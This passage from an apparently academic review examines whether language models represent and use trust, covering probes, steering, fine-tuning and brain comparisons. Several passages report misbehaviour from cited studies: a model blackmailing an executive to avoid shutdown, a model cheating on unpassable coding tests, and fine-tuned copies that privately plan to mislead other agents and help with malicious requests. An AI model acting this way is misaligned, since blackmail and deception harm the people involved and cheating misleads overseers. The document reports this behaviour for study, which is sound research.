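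The theories include those of Mayer and colleagues, McAllister, and Castelfranchi and Falcone. Marsh's theory treats trust as the probability that someone will act well, and McKnight's is about trust between people who have just begun working together. The table's last column shows each average recalculated without risk and benevolence.

| Theory | Concepts | Average cosine with trust | Concepts above 0.6 | Average without risk and benevolence |
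|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 10 | 0.730 | 8 | 0.730 |
| Marsh | 9 | 0.697 | 7 | 0.697 |
| McAllister | 5 | 0.670 | 4 | 0.670 |
| McKnight | 6 | 0.664 | 5 | 0.826 |
| Mayer | 9 | 0.453 | 5 | 0.725 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of trust is closest to Castelfranchi's theory. Mayer's theory ranks last because of two of its nine concepts, risk (−0.846) and benevolence (−0.143). The other seven average 0.725, almost the same as Castelfranchi's average. McKnight's theory also includes benevolence and would move from fourth place to first without it.

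The prompts give good reason to doubt the score for risk. In the positive stories, Katherine was willing to take a risk to help Alice, and in the negative ones she was not. But for Mayer and colleagues, the risk in trust is that the other person may let you down. Someone who runs into a burning building to save a stranger takes a risk for the stranger without trusting him. In a suitable positive story, Katherine would give Alice her only copy of a file, and in the negative one she would keep a backup.

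In the positive stories for benevolence, Alice helped Katherine and expected nothing in return, and in the negative ones she harmed Katherine out of spite. The opposite of benevolence is usually milder than spite. A colleague who helps only when it benefits her, for example, is neither benevolent nor spiteful. In Debnath and colleagues' example for willingness, the opposite is just a refusal to help. The benevolence direction may therefore reflect hostility as much as kindness. This excuse is less convincing than the one for risk, because people do trust kind colleagues more than spiteful ones.

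The other concepts are also questionable. The list for Mayer and colleagues includes cooperation and predictability, which they carefully distinguished from trust. Counting concepts above 0.6 also favours theories with long lists. Castelfranchi's theory has the most, with eight of its ten concepts above 0.6, but McKnight's has the highest proportion, with five of six. The ranking is too fragile to show which theory the model follows.

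### Trust or pleasantness

Concept directions often overlap because many concepts are partly about good and bad. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 32 scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. Three shared dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the directions in a small Llama model and more than 33% in a large one, compared with about 9% expected if the scales were unrelated. The first dimension separated good from bad, as it does in people's ratings of words. Kozlowski and Boutyline left out the scale trustworthy–untrustworthy because it was too similar to true–untrue.

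Nearly all the concepts in the five theories are good qualities, such as competence and honesty, and might resemble trust for that reason alone. Debnath and colleagues chose a cosine of 0.6 as their threshold because 20% of the pairs among 60 general concepts exceeded it. But half of those concepts were positive and half negative, and a positive concept is unlikely to be similar to a negative one. If all the pairs above 0.6 had the same sign, about 41% of same-sign pairs would exceed the threshold. A cosine above 0.6 between trust and another good quality is therefore fairly ordinary. Of the 20 separate concepts in the theories, 14 (70%) exceeded it, which is more than 41% but still weak evidence of a specific link with trust.

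Pleasantness cannot be the whole explanation, because the benevolence direction pointed slightly away from trust even though kindness is clearly more pleasant than spite. The result for risk is also odd, since an unrelated concept should have a cosine near zero, and −0.846 is almost the reverse of trust. Some other difference between the sets of stories, such as length or wording, may have influenced the directions. In the published example for willingness, the positive story begins with Alice's name, while the negative one begins with Katherine's and contains a "but".

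Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, took more precautions when computing directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They subtracted the average over all emotions, which removes what emotional stories have in common, and then removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. The largest remaining dimension still correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness (0.81), but it accounted for only 26% of the variation among the directions. The directions therefore contained a good deal besides pleasantness, and directions for trust might too.

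Stories that separate trust from mood would test whether the trust direction tracks more than pleasantness. In one, Katherine cheerfully checks every line of Alice's code before they go to lunch. In another, Katherine, exhausted and miserable, gives Alice the only key to the server. If the second story scored higher on the trust direction, the direction would be tracking something other than pleasantness. The reviews need a similar test, because each writer described one good purchase and one bad one, and readers may have found happy customers more or less believable than unhappy ones. To rule this out, the probes would have to work within the good experiences and within the bad ones.

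Averaging over all 28 layers of GPT-J creates another problem, because it mixes different kinds of information and may not correspond to anything the model computes. Sofroniew and colleagues found that early layers mostly reflect the emotional tone of individual words, while later ones take account of context. They used a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that two layers can represent emotions similarly overall and still have different directions for pleasantness. It also reports that which model wrote the stories made a large difference to how well the directions captured emotional intensity.

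### New texts and small changes

A probe can do well on new examples from its own dataset and still fail elsewhere. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to detect a character's emotion even when the character did not express it. On unseen dialogues of the same five kinds, its accuracy in identifying which of 15 emotions was present ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with 7% by chance. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

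If a direction computed from stories about engineers represents trust in general, it should also separate loans to reliable borrowers from loans to unreliable ones, or friends who share secrets from friends who do not. The trust studies did not test this. The review probes were tested on more answers to the same questionnaire, and Debnath and colleagues did not use their directions to classify new text.

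Comparing nearly identical texts can rule out many differences in wording as the cause of a change in activity. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages from a user who had just taken a painkiller, and changed only the dose. A dangerous dose increased activity along the "terrified" direction in later layers, so the model was responding to what the number meant. A similar test for trust could use the river forecaster with a record of 18 correct predictions out of 20. Changing the 18 to 2 should greatly reduce activity along a trust direction.

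### Information that a model has but does not use

Successful decoding shows that the activations contain information about trust, but not that the model uses it. Control tasks do not show this either. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, high selectivity indicates that the activations really encode a property, but a model can encode a property without using it.

 

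The review study contains a hint of such a gap. Llama's best head predicted readers' ratings with 66.5% accuracy, but Llama's own answers were right only 56.8% of the time, hardly better than always answering "high". Part of the difference is luck in choosing the best head. There are clearer cases outside research on trust. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe of the final layer recovered the correct answer to 73.9% of the questions that the model had got wrong.

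A failed probe does not prove that a part of a network is irrelevant to the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

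Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this gap within a single probe, which distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and made two ranked lists, one by how closely each feature matched the probe and one by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing these shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that were only on the probe list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

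The size of the gap is uncertain. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so a larger effect was to be expected. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. Still, the features that best matched the probe were poor indicators of what the model used, and a trust probe could have the same weakness.

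Using information about trust is also different from trusting. GPT-J only processed stories about trust between other people. The models in the review study came closer to trusting because they judged the writers themselves, but they did not depend on any writer for anything. Concluding from a trust direction alone that a model trusts someone would be a reverse inference, like inferring fear of betrayal from insula activity.

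It is better to examine a model's activity just before it decides whether to rely on someone. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotional activity at the end of a user's message was almost unrelated to activity just before the assistant's reply (a correlation of 0.11), so the model separates the user's emotions from those that suit its answer. An experimenter could make the same comparison with a user who trusts a dishonest accountant. If the trust direction were active while the model processed the user's message, but inactive just before the model decided whether to check the accountant's figures, it would distinguish the user's trust from the model's own readiness to rely on the accountant. The experimenter would have to change that activity to learn whether it affects the decision.

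## Changing a model's trust by steering and training

To find out whether a model uses the information about trust in its activations, researchers have to change something inside the model and see how its behaviour changes. They can alter the activations while the model runs, or the weights by training it further.

### Steering, patching and sparse autoencoders

Steering adds a concept direction to the activations at one or more layers as the model works:

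new activations = old activations + α × direction

If the activations are (1, 2), the trust direction is (3, 4) and α is 0.5, the new activations are (2.5, 4). If α is −0.5, they are (−0.5, 0). All later layers use the changed activations. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so a consistent change in the model's answers must come from the addition. If α is too large, the model writes nonsense, so researchers have to keep α within a range where the answers are still coherent.

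Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a researcher has one prompt about a partner who always repays and another about a partner who never does. She records the activations for the first prompt and pastes some of them into the run on the second. If the model then sends the bad partner as much money as it would send the good one, the pasted activations contain the information that determines the amount. She can then paste fewer and fewer of them to narrow down where this information is.

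Both methods are imprecise if the direction or the pasted activations mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that helps separate them. It is trained to rebuild a model's activations as accurately as possible from the sum of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Because only a few features are active for any one token, each often has a recognisable meaning, such as equal shares or sadness. Researchers can raise or lower selected features and leave the rest unchanged.

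### A generosity direction in the trust game

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used all three tools on Llama 3.1 8B. They started with a dictator game in which the model divided $100. Two prompts differed only in whether they called the model a generous or a selfish decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% when called generous, 22.1% when called selfish and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.

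The researchers then selected 2,048 features, out of more than eight million, that differed between the two prompts even when the budget or the wording changed. They classified 655 of these by whether the features were relatively more active during reasoning tasks, such as maths problems, or during quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Under the generous prompt, giving the reasoning features their "selfish" values reduced the gift by 10.3 percentage points. The same change reduced it by 1.0 point when applied to the quick-judgement features and by 0.6 points when applied to an equally large random set of unclassified features. The gifts under the two prompts differed by 27 points, so the reasoning features alone accounted for more than a third of the gap.

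Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 features into a steering direction and applied it to other games, without calling the model generous or selfish. The unsteered model invested 16.4% of its money as the first player in the trust game. Steering towards generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering towards selfishness cut it to 2.8%.

This is a large effect on the standard measure of trust, but the direction came from a game in which the recipient cannot return anything, so there is no reason for it to contain an expectation about a partner. Steering with it also increased contributions to a common pool and gifts in dictator games with multiplied transfers. Generosity would explain both these results and the trust-game result.

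The unsteered model's choices also show little sign of trust. It gave away 46.4% of its money in the dictator game, where nothing could come back, and invested only 16.4% in the trust game, where something could. The economists' method of subtracting the first figure from the second gives −30 points. A preference for equal outcomes could explain much of this drop, because the trust game tripled the money sent and this dictator game did not. A player with $100 who wants both sides to end up with the same amount gives $50 in the dictator game, but sends only $25 in the trust game if nothing is likely to come back, since that leaves each side with $75. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the chance of repayment led the model to send more.

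Even "generosity" may overstate what the direction represents. In the ultimatum game, where one player offers a split and the other can reject it, steering raised the lowest offer that the model would accept, whereas a more generous player would accept less. The direction may represent equal division, or perhaps just the number 50, since some of the features promote words such as "split" and "50" and others promote "zero" and "0". To rule out a simple effect on numbers, Zhang and colleagues used the direction to steer the model on three puzzles with numerical answers, and the answers barely changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and steering is less likely to change an answer that the model already strongly favours. A better test is to let the model choose a number freely when the choice affects nobody else. The researchers ran such a test, in which the model divided $100 between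 a safe asset and a risky one, but they plot the results without discussing them.

### What a change in trust should look like

An intervention can test discriminant validity more strictly than a comparison of scores can, because the researcher can see which behaviours change together. The table shows what should happen if an intervention raises only one thing. In one version, a random device sets how much the model gets back, and the other player keeps the rest.

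| What the intervention raises | Sent to a person in the trust game | Given in the dictator game | Sent when a device decides the return | Return expected from a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in people | More | Same | Same | More |
| Generosity | More | More | More | Same |
| Willingness to take risks | More | Same | More | Same |
| Preference for large numbers | More | More | More | More |

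The first column is the same in every row, so we can learn very little from a change in the trust game alone. Zhang and colleagues' direction produced "more" in the first two columns, which fits generosity or a preference for large numbers. Real interventions may raise several things at once, in which case researchers have to compare the sizes of the effects.

The last column matters most for trust, and Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, come closest to testing it. They instructed Qwen 2.5 7B to answer 50 moral dilemmas either altruistically or self-interestedly, then subtracted the average activations for the self-interested answers from those for the altruistic ones to get an altruism direction. In the dictator game, steering along this direction raised the average gift from $15 to $55 out of $100. Steering against it had weaker effects, and strong steering against it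 increased some gifts. Selfishness may therefore not be the exact reverse of altruism inside the model, and researchers should not assume that distrust is the exact reverse of trust.

Sun and Zhang made another direction from instructions to expect either kindness or selfishness from other people. When the model predicted how much the other player would give it, this expectation direction changed the predictions more than the altruism direction did, so the model's generosity and its expectations of others are at least partly separate. That is encouraging, because researchers studying trust need to change the expectation without changing generosity. But Sun and Zhang tested the expectation direction only on predictions. If it also raised the amount the model sent in the trust game without changing the amount it gave in the dictator game, the results would match the first row of the table.

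Their work with a forgiveness direction shows that judging trust from what a model writes can be misleading. In some trust games, the partner had previously kept all the money. As the steering got stronger, another model rated the answers as more forgiving, but the steered model sent less money. It wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence and sent around $30. A forgiving but prudent person might do the same. Still, a study that rated only the text would have reported the wrong direction of change in behaviour.

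### Training on descriptions of users

Kumar and colleagues changed a model's expectations by fine-tuning it on documents they generated about how people use AI assistants. The documents included news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, and were based on 1,625 scenarios from public usage reports. Each document had four versions with the same task, setting and genre but a different main motive for the users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate interests, or simply finishing the task. In one set of policy briefs, for example, researchers ask an assistant to review the literature on a subject, in one version to make the findings accessible and in another to hide contrary evidence from funders.

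Each of the four sets contained 12,358 training documents, or about 11 million words. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each set, varying only the random seed. The main comparison is between the "prosocial" copies, which learned that users mostly want to help others, and the "antisocial" copies, which learned that users mostly want to exploit them.

The training changed how the copies described users, and it apparently changed more than their wording. Kumar and colleagues had used statements about cities and translations to fit a truth direction in the original model's activations. When they applied this direction to each fine-tuned copy, claims from that copy's own training documents scored as truer than claims from the other three sets. Negating a copy's own claims lowered their scores.

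The copies then played the trust game as first players, starting with $10. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each copy to predict how much it would get back if it sent all $10. With no information about the other player's past, prosocial copies predicted larger returns than antisocial ones, and they sent more to strangers and to users of AI assistants.

Other prompts included a record of ten exchanges with earlier participants. The record was either fair, with substantial repayments, or exploitative, with very small ones. The table shows the average amount sent.

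| Other player and record | Original model | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, fair | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI-assistant user, fair | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device, fair | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

### Which rival explanations the controls remove

The antisocial copies sent $7.26 to a person with a fair record and $0.08 to one with an exploitative record, so they had not just picked up a habit of sending little. The prosocial copies reacted more strangely, sending nothing to a person after three exploitative exchanges but $4.30 after ten, although the longer record contained the shorter one.

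The most informative control replaced the person with a random device, as in the oxytocin experiments. Given the same exploitative record, the antisocial copies sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a device. If they had been avoiding risk, low returns or sending money in general, they would have held money back from the device too. Their reaction therefore depended on a person having made the decision.

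It is odd that the copies with antisocial training sent $7.19 to a device that had returned very little. The original model sent it $3.64, about as much as it sent to the exploitative person. Antisocial training lowered the amount sent to the person by $3.85 and raised the amount sent to the device by $3.55, and distrust explains only the drop. One possibility is that fine-tuning on any of these documents makes the model more willing to send money, and that distrust counteracts this when a person is in charge. The results for the fair device fit this explanation, since both sets of copies sent it far more than the original model did. Another possibility is that the copies took "random" to mean that past returns did not predict the next one.

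The two versions also differ in who receives the money. With a person, it goes to somebody who has exploited others, but with a device, it goes to somebody who has done nothing wrong. A model might refuse to send money to an exploiter to punish bad behaviour, regardless of the return it predicts. An experimenter could test this with a dictator game in which the recipient has an exploitative record. If the antisocial copies gave such a recipient nothing but gave freely to an innocent one, punishment or dislike would be a better explanation than distrust.

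The ordinary dictator game was meant to control for generosity, and it shows that the training changed generosity too. Prosocial copies gave more to users of AI assistants than antisocial copies did. The antisocial copies gave $0.87 on average, but the reported spread implies that two of the three gave nothing and the third gave about $2.60. Subtracting gifts from trust-game transfers would not give a reliable measure of trust, because the gifts varied so much and came from a different set of prompts than the results in the table.

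The original model treated an ordinary person and an AI-assistant user with the same fair record almost identically, while the antisocial copies sent the user about half as much as the person. General stinginess cannot explain that difference. The copies might also have suspected that the records were fake, so Kumar and colleagues marked some of a person's records as verified by the platform. The prosocial and antisocial copies still differed substantially.

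The antisocial documents describe assistants helping people to exploit others, so besides distrust, the model might have learned to behave like those assistants. The researchers therefore wrote a new antisocial set that left out most descriptions of how assistants behave. Copies trained on it reported equally low trust in AI users, 1.0 on a five-point scale, so the stated distrust does not depend on those descriptions. But when they played, these copies sent $7.25 to an AI user with a fair record, about twice as much as copies trained on the first antisocial set. They also gave a person $9.39 in the dictator game but sent a stranger only $5.14 in the trust game, so, like Llama, they gave more when the recipient could not return anything.

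Copies trained on articles about misbehaving AI endorsed antisocial claims, such as that users are mostly exploiters, 7.8% of the time, close to the original model's 6.7%. But they predicted that a stranger sent $10 would return only $7.52, compared with $9.73 for the antisocial copies and $11.30 for the original model. Training can therefore make a model more pessimistic about strangers even when the training text is not about exploitative people.

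Kumar and colleagues tested whether any gloomy text would have the same effect by training a copy on stories of bad luck in which nobody is to blame, such as a frost that destroys an orchard. This copy did not express the antisocial beliefs or treat ordinary requests as suspicious. But it sent $2.50 in the trust game, while the original model sent $3.50 in the same comparison, even though it predicted about the same return. Gloomy text may therefore reduce transfers without reducing trust, but the drop could also be due to chance because the result comes from a single training run.

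The experimenters were also concerned that the documents made up an unrealistic share of the training text. When antisocial documents were only 1% of the text, the copies still endorsed the antisocial claims 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on ordinary web text alone. This supports the finding about beliefs, but the evidence on transfers is less clear because the amount sent did not follow the beliefs closely as the share of antisocial documents increased.

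The researchers also intervened inside the fine-tuned copies, whose prosocial and antisocial versions differed by $1.66 in the amount sent. Steering the copies along a direction for negative emotions, within about four times the natural difference between the two versions, changed that amount by at most $0.13. Limiting how far the copies drifted from the usual assistant character also made little difference. These results make negative emotions and a changed character less likely explanations, but don't rule them out. Much stronger emotional steering did change transfers, and the directions tested may have missed the relevant part of the change.

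Other results suggest that antisocial training affected the copies' own character as well as their view of people. On a test of Machiavellianism, they chose the manipulative answers 96% of the time, compared with 22% for the original model. They also saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, which looks like distrust. But they gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did, whereas a model that had only become distrustful should have given less.

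A partner's record in the trust game also had a very large effect on the copies' suspicion. But when the copies saw five earlier requests from a user and then an ambiguous one, it made no difference whether the earlier requests had been kind or exploitative. If a single state of trust produced both behaviours, one would expect the user's history to matter too.

Kumar and colleagues also placed antisocial copies in a simulated fishery, where five agents share a lake and the remaining fish double each month. When one antisocial copy shared the lake with four copies of the original model, it took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while each of the others took 10. None of the 15 groups sustained the fish population for a year. Distrust could lead an agent to take fish before others do, but in every run the antisocial copy also privately planned to mislead the group. The training therefore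 seems to have produced untrustworthiness as well as distrust.

### When expectations and transfers disagree

If trust explains how much a model sends, models that predict a higher return should generally send more. In several comparisons they did not. The original Qwen model predicted that sending $10 to a stranger would return $11.30, a profit, but it sent only $1.54 on average. The antisocial copies predicted a return of $9.73, a loss, and sent $3.47. The prosocial and antisocial copies are easier to compare with each other because they had similar training. When an AI user had a fair record, the two sets of copies predicted almost the same return ($14.90 and $15.20), yet the prosocial copies sent over twice as much.

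Some of this may be due to a coarse measure. The researchers had the model choose among five ranges, then averaged the midpoints, weighted by the probability it gave each range. In the version they describe in most detail, the midpoints run from $2.50 to $27, so a model that had no idea and spread its probability evenly would appear to expect $14.60. Both expectations are close to that figure, so their similarity could hide a real difference.

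Repeating the experiment on another model made measurement error a less plausible explanation. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of OLMo 3.1 32B on the same four sets of documents. The copies adopted the intended beliefs about users, and the prosocial ones again sent more to a stranger than the antisocial ones did ($3.40, compared with $1.10). But the prosocial copies expected slightly less back ($12.60, compared with $13.20), so a higher expected return does not appear to explain why they sent more.

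The result with the random device also differed in OLMo. Antisocial copies sent $3.50 to a device with an exploitative record and $1.50 to a person with the same record, a much smaller gap than in Qwen. Prosocial copies sent the device $6.50, whereas in Qwen they had sent it less than the antisocial copies did. Antisocial OLMo copies therefore sent less than prosocial ones to both strangers and the device, which would be expected if the training had mainly made them less generous or more cautious.

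In both families of models, documents about exploitative users lead a model to send less to strangers than documents about kind users do. The antisocial copies in both families also hold back more from a person than from a device with the same bad record. This second finding is the better evidence of something like distrust, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The models in both families have 32 billion parameters (weights), so the results may not extend to larger commercial models.

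### Emotion concepts in Claude

Research on emotions provides the best example of how to support a functional claim. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic derived 171 emotion directions from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about each emotion without naming it, then steered the model with those directions to see how they affect its behavior.

In one experiment, Claude chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Steering towards "blissful" while Claude read an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the directions that were more active for activities Claude already preferred also tended to raise ratings more when the researchers added them (a correlation of 0.85). The correlational evidence therefore agreed with the effects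 of steering, which the trust studies cannot yet show.

In another experiment, Claude played an assistant in a fictional company who learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. When researchers steered Claude towards "desperate" by about 5% of the usual size of its activations, it blackmailed the executive in 72% of cases. The same amount of steering towards "calm" reduced this to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against desperation and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. On one of these tasks, it cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so its text alone would not have revealed the cause.

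The effects also differed between emotions in ways that a contrast between good and bad mood cannot explain. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Moderate steering towards anger increased it, but extreme steering led Claude to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten with. Researchers would likewise need to show that a trust direction has different effects from directions for generosity and pleasantness.

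None of the 171 words is "trust" or "trusting". The closest include "suspicious", "skeptical", "paranoid", "vulnerable", "safe" and "dependent". The "paranoid" direction became active in training transcripts where Claude checked and rechecked its answers. Distrust should produce more checking, but the model was checking its own work, and the researchers observed this link without testing it by steering. Among the activities, the closest item was being trusted with something important, which Claude rated highly, but this concerns trust placed in the model.

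Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion, which the model's internal representations of that emotion help to produce. They do not conclude that the model feels anything, and they warn that the mechanisms may be quite unlike human ones. Human emotions involve a body and are normally a person's own, while the directions in Claude apply equally to the user, the assistant and characters in a story.

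They also found that the directions mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers found no lasting state like this in the model. They point out that a language model may not need one, because it can look back at earlier text when the emotion becomes relevant again.

This difference would matter even more for trust, which is usually a lasting attitude towards a particular person. A study of trust would have to show that increasing a model's trust in Anna does not increase its trust in Ben, and that the effect returns when Anna reappears many messages later.

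A researcher could build a suitable direction by comparing prompts in which Anna has kept her promises with prompts in which she has broken them, instead of comparing prompts that call the model generous or selfish. The researcher would then steer the model along this direction while it processes Anna's name. If the direction represents trust, the model should rely on Anna more, and so invest more with her, without giving her more in a dictator game. If its gifts to Anna rose as much as its investments, the direction would be another generosity direction.

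## Whether likeness to the brain supports the comparison

Steering can show that a network has a state that works like trust. The mechanistic claim also requires the network and the human brain to produce that state by similar steps. Researchers have compared networks with brains in several ways, mostly for vision and language. Nobody appears to have compared a language model's activations with brain recordings of people deciding whether to trust. We therefore have to use results from other fields to judge what such a comparison could establish.

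### Artificial and biological neurons

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. The program multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the total and the output are both 0.4. If the second weight were −0.4, the total would be −0.2 and the output would be zero. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) describes a deep network as several layers of such units.

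A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals through junctions called synapses and sends out brief electrical pulses. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a similar variety of proteins at each synapse, as Jonas and Kording (2017) note in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Neurons also behave partly at random, and some of the chemicals they release spread beyond the synapse. The branches that receive a neuron's inputs may do important calculations of their own.

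Some of these differences matter for trust. A standard language model has no obvious counterpart to a hormone such as oxytocin, which can reach many neurons at once. When a person learns that a partner cheats, synapses probably change, whereas in a model only the activations change.

A network could still resemble the brain at a coarser level, for example by estimating a partner's intentions before deciding how much to send. The essay *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* points out that terms like "brain-like" are vague. One brain area supports memory and another processes simple visual features, and scientists can describe each by its single neurons, its overall patterns of activity or the effects of damage to it. The claim that a network trusts in a "brain-like way" therefore means little unless it specifies the brain area and the level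 of description.

### Predicting brain recordings

The most common comparison tests whether a model's activations can predict brain activity. As Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, people listen to a story in a scanner, and researchers run the same text through a language model. They use some of the recordings to fit a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from a weighted sum of the model's activations, allowing a few seconds for blood flow to respond. They then apply the formula to recordings they have not used and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

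Language models can be used to predict how the brain's language areas respond to new sentences. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) cites this as evidence of some correspondence between the models and those areas, but not a one-to-one match.

The formula can succeed whenever the activations contain information about something that the brain area also responds to. If stories about betrayal excite the amygdala, ratings of how threatening each sentence is would predict some of the activity there, but that would not show that the ratings work like an amygdala.

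The study by Sourati and colleagues comes closest to the subject of trust because it included social content. They used prompts or extra training to make six versions of each of three language models, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. Using brain recordings from 62 people, they tested whether each version was best at predicting activity in the regions that earlier research had linked to its subject. In all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, the matching versions ranked above chance on average, and 12 of these results were statistically significant. Training on styles such as pirate English changed the models more but did not produce this pattern.

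Inside the matching region, the correlation for the matching version was on average only 0.0006 to 0.0014 higher than for the other five. The people in the scanner were just listening or reading, so they had nothing at stake and nobody to rely on.

*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) is closer to social life because it uses brain recordings of seven people in conversation about topics such as family and happy moments. But it examines eight regions linked to producing and understanding language, which do not include the caudate, the amygdala or the insula. The studies that looked for trust in a model's activations, by Yeo and colleagues and by Debnath and colleagues, did not use brain recordings.

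### Comparing patterns of similarity

The other main method, representational similarity analysis, compares which items a brain and a network treat as alike. In a made-up example, a person and a model both read three one-line stories, and a researcher records two numbers from each.

| Story | Brain | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps a promise | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Ben repays a loan | (5, 1) | (1, 6) |
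| Carla hides a debt | (5, 5) | (13, 6) |

She then calculates the distance between each pair of stories, separately for the brain and the model. In the brain, the distance between Anna's story and Carla's is √((5 − 2)² + (5 − 1)²) = 5.

| Pair | Distance in brain | Distance in model |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 3 | 5 |
| Ben and Carla | 4 | 12 |
| Anna and Carla | 5 | 13 |

Finally, she correlates the two columns of distances and gets 0.92. In both the brain and the model, Anna's story is most like Ben's and least like Carla's. The method does not require any single number in the model to correspond to one in the brain, so researchers can use it on very different systems.

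Two unrelated systems would put three distances in the same order one time in six. Real studies therefore use many more items, and 100 stories would give 4,950 pairs. But even with more items, a match may come from something other than trust. Consider a program that records two numbers for each story: 3 if it is about money and 0 if not, then 4 if it is unpleasant and 0 if not. Its patterns for the three stories are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), so its distances are 3, 4 and 5. These match the brain perfectly, although the program has no information about trust. To rule out this kind of match, the researcher would need stories in which trust varies independently of money and pleasantness.

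### Localisers in language models

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a short test called a localiser. The person reads sentences and lists of made-up words, and the areas that respond more to the sentences count as language areas. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave this test to language models. They ran 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words through each model, recorded the activations after each layer and selected the 1% of units that most clearly favoured sentences, which is about 1,300 units in a Llama model with 131,072.

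The researchers then disabled the language units in ten models. Before this, the example models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word "fool", but it still completed the sentence correctly when the researchers disabled the same number of random units. Disabling language units that made up just 0.125% of a model's units clearly lowered scores on tests of grammar and comprehension. The language units also predicted activity in human language areas better than random units did, but only when the researchers used a small share of each model's units.

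Results were much weaker for theory of mind, which matters more for trust because people use it to judge a partner's intentions. The standard localiser contrasts ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story involve an inaccurate representation, but only the first requires thinking about what someone believes. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised theory-of-mind units in only four of ten models, but language units in every model they tested. They caution that their models had no more than 13 billion parameters and that they used only one theory-of-mind test.

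Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which used more tests and some larger models. They gave 11 language models three theory-of-mind tests. Disabling the theory-of-mind units did not lower scores significantly more than disabling random units or the units that responded least. On all three tests, disabling units selected with arithmetic problems lowered scores more than disabling the theory-of-mind units.

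In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a clearer separation by looking for neurons that affect the answer instead of ones that merely respond strongly. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference. Across 46 tasks and six models, tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of their most important neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds.

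Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of these neurons with those from the alternative version of the problem. Doing this to the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and 2.0% on tasks of other kinds. For language neurons, the drops were 20.4% on other language tasks and less than 0.5% on tasks of other kinds. The social neurons were therefore specialized, but less so than the language neurons.

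Four of the models in this study were also in the study by Jamaa and colleagues, so the choice of models probably does not explain why the results differ. The results more likely differ because the studies selected neurons differently and used different tasks. If so, a researcher looking for trust in a model should start with neurons that change its decision to rely on someone, rather than those most active during stories about trust.

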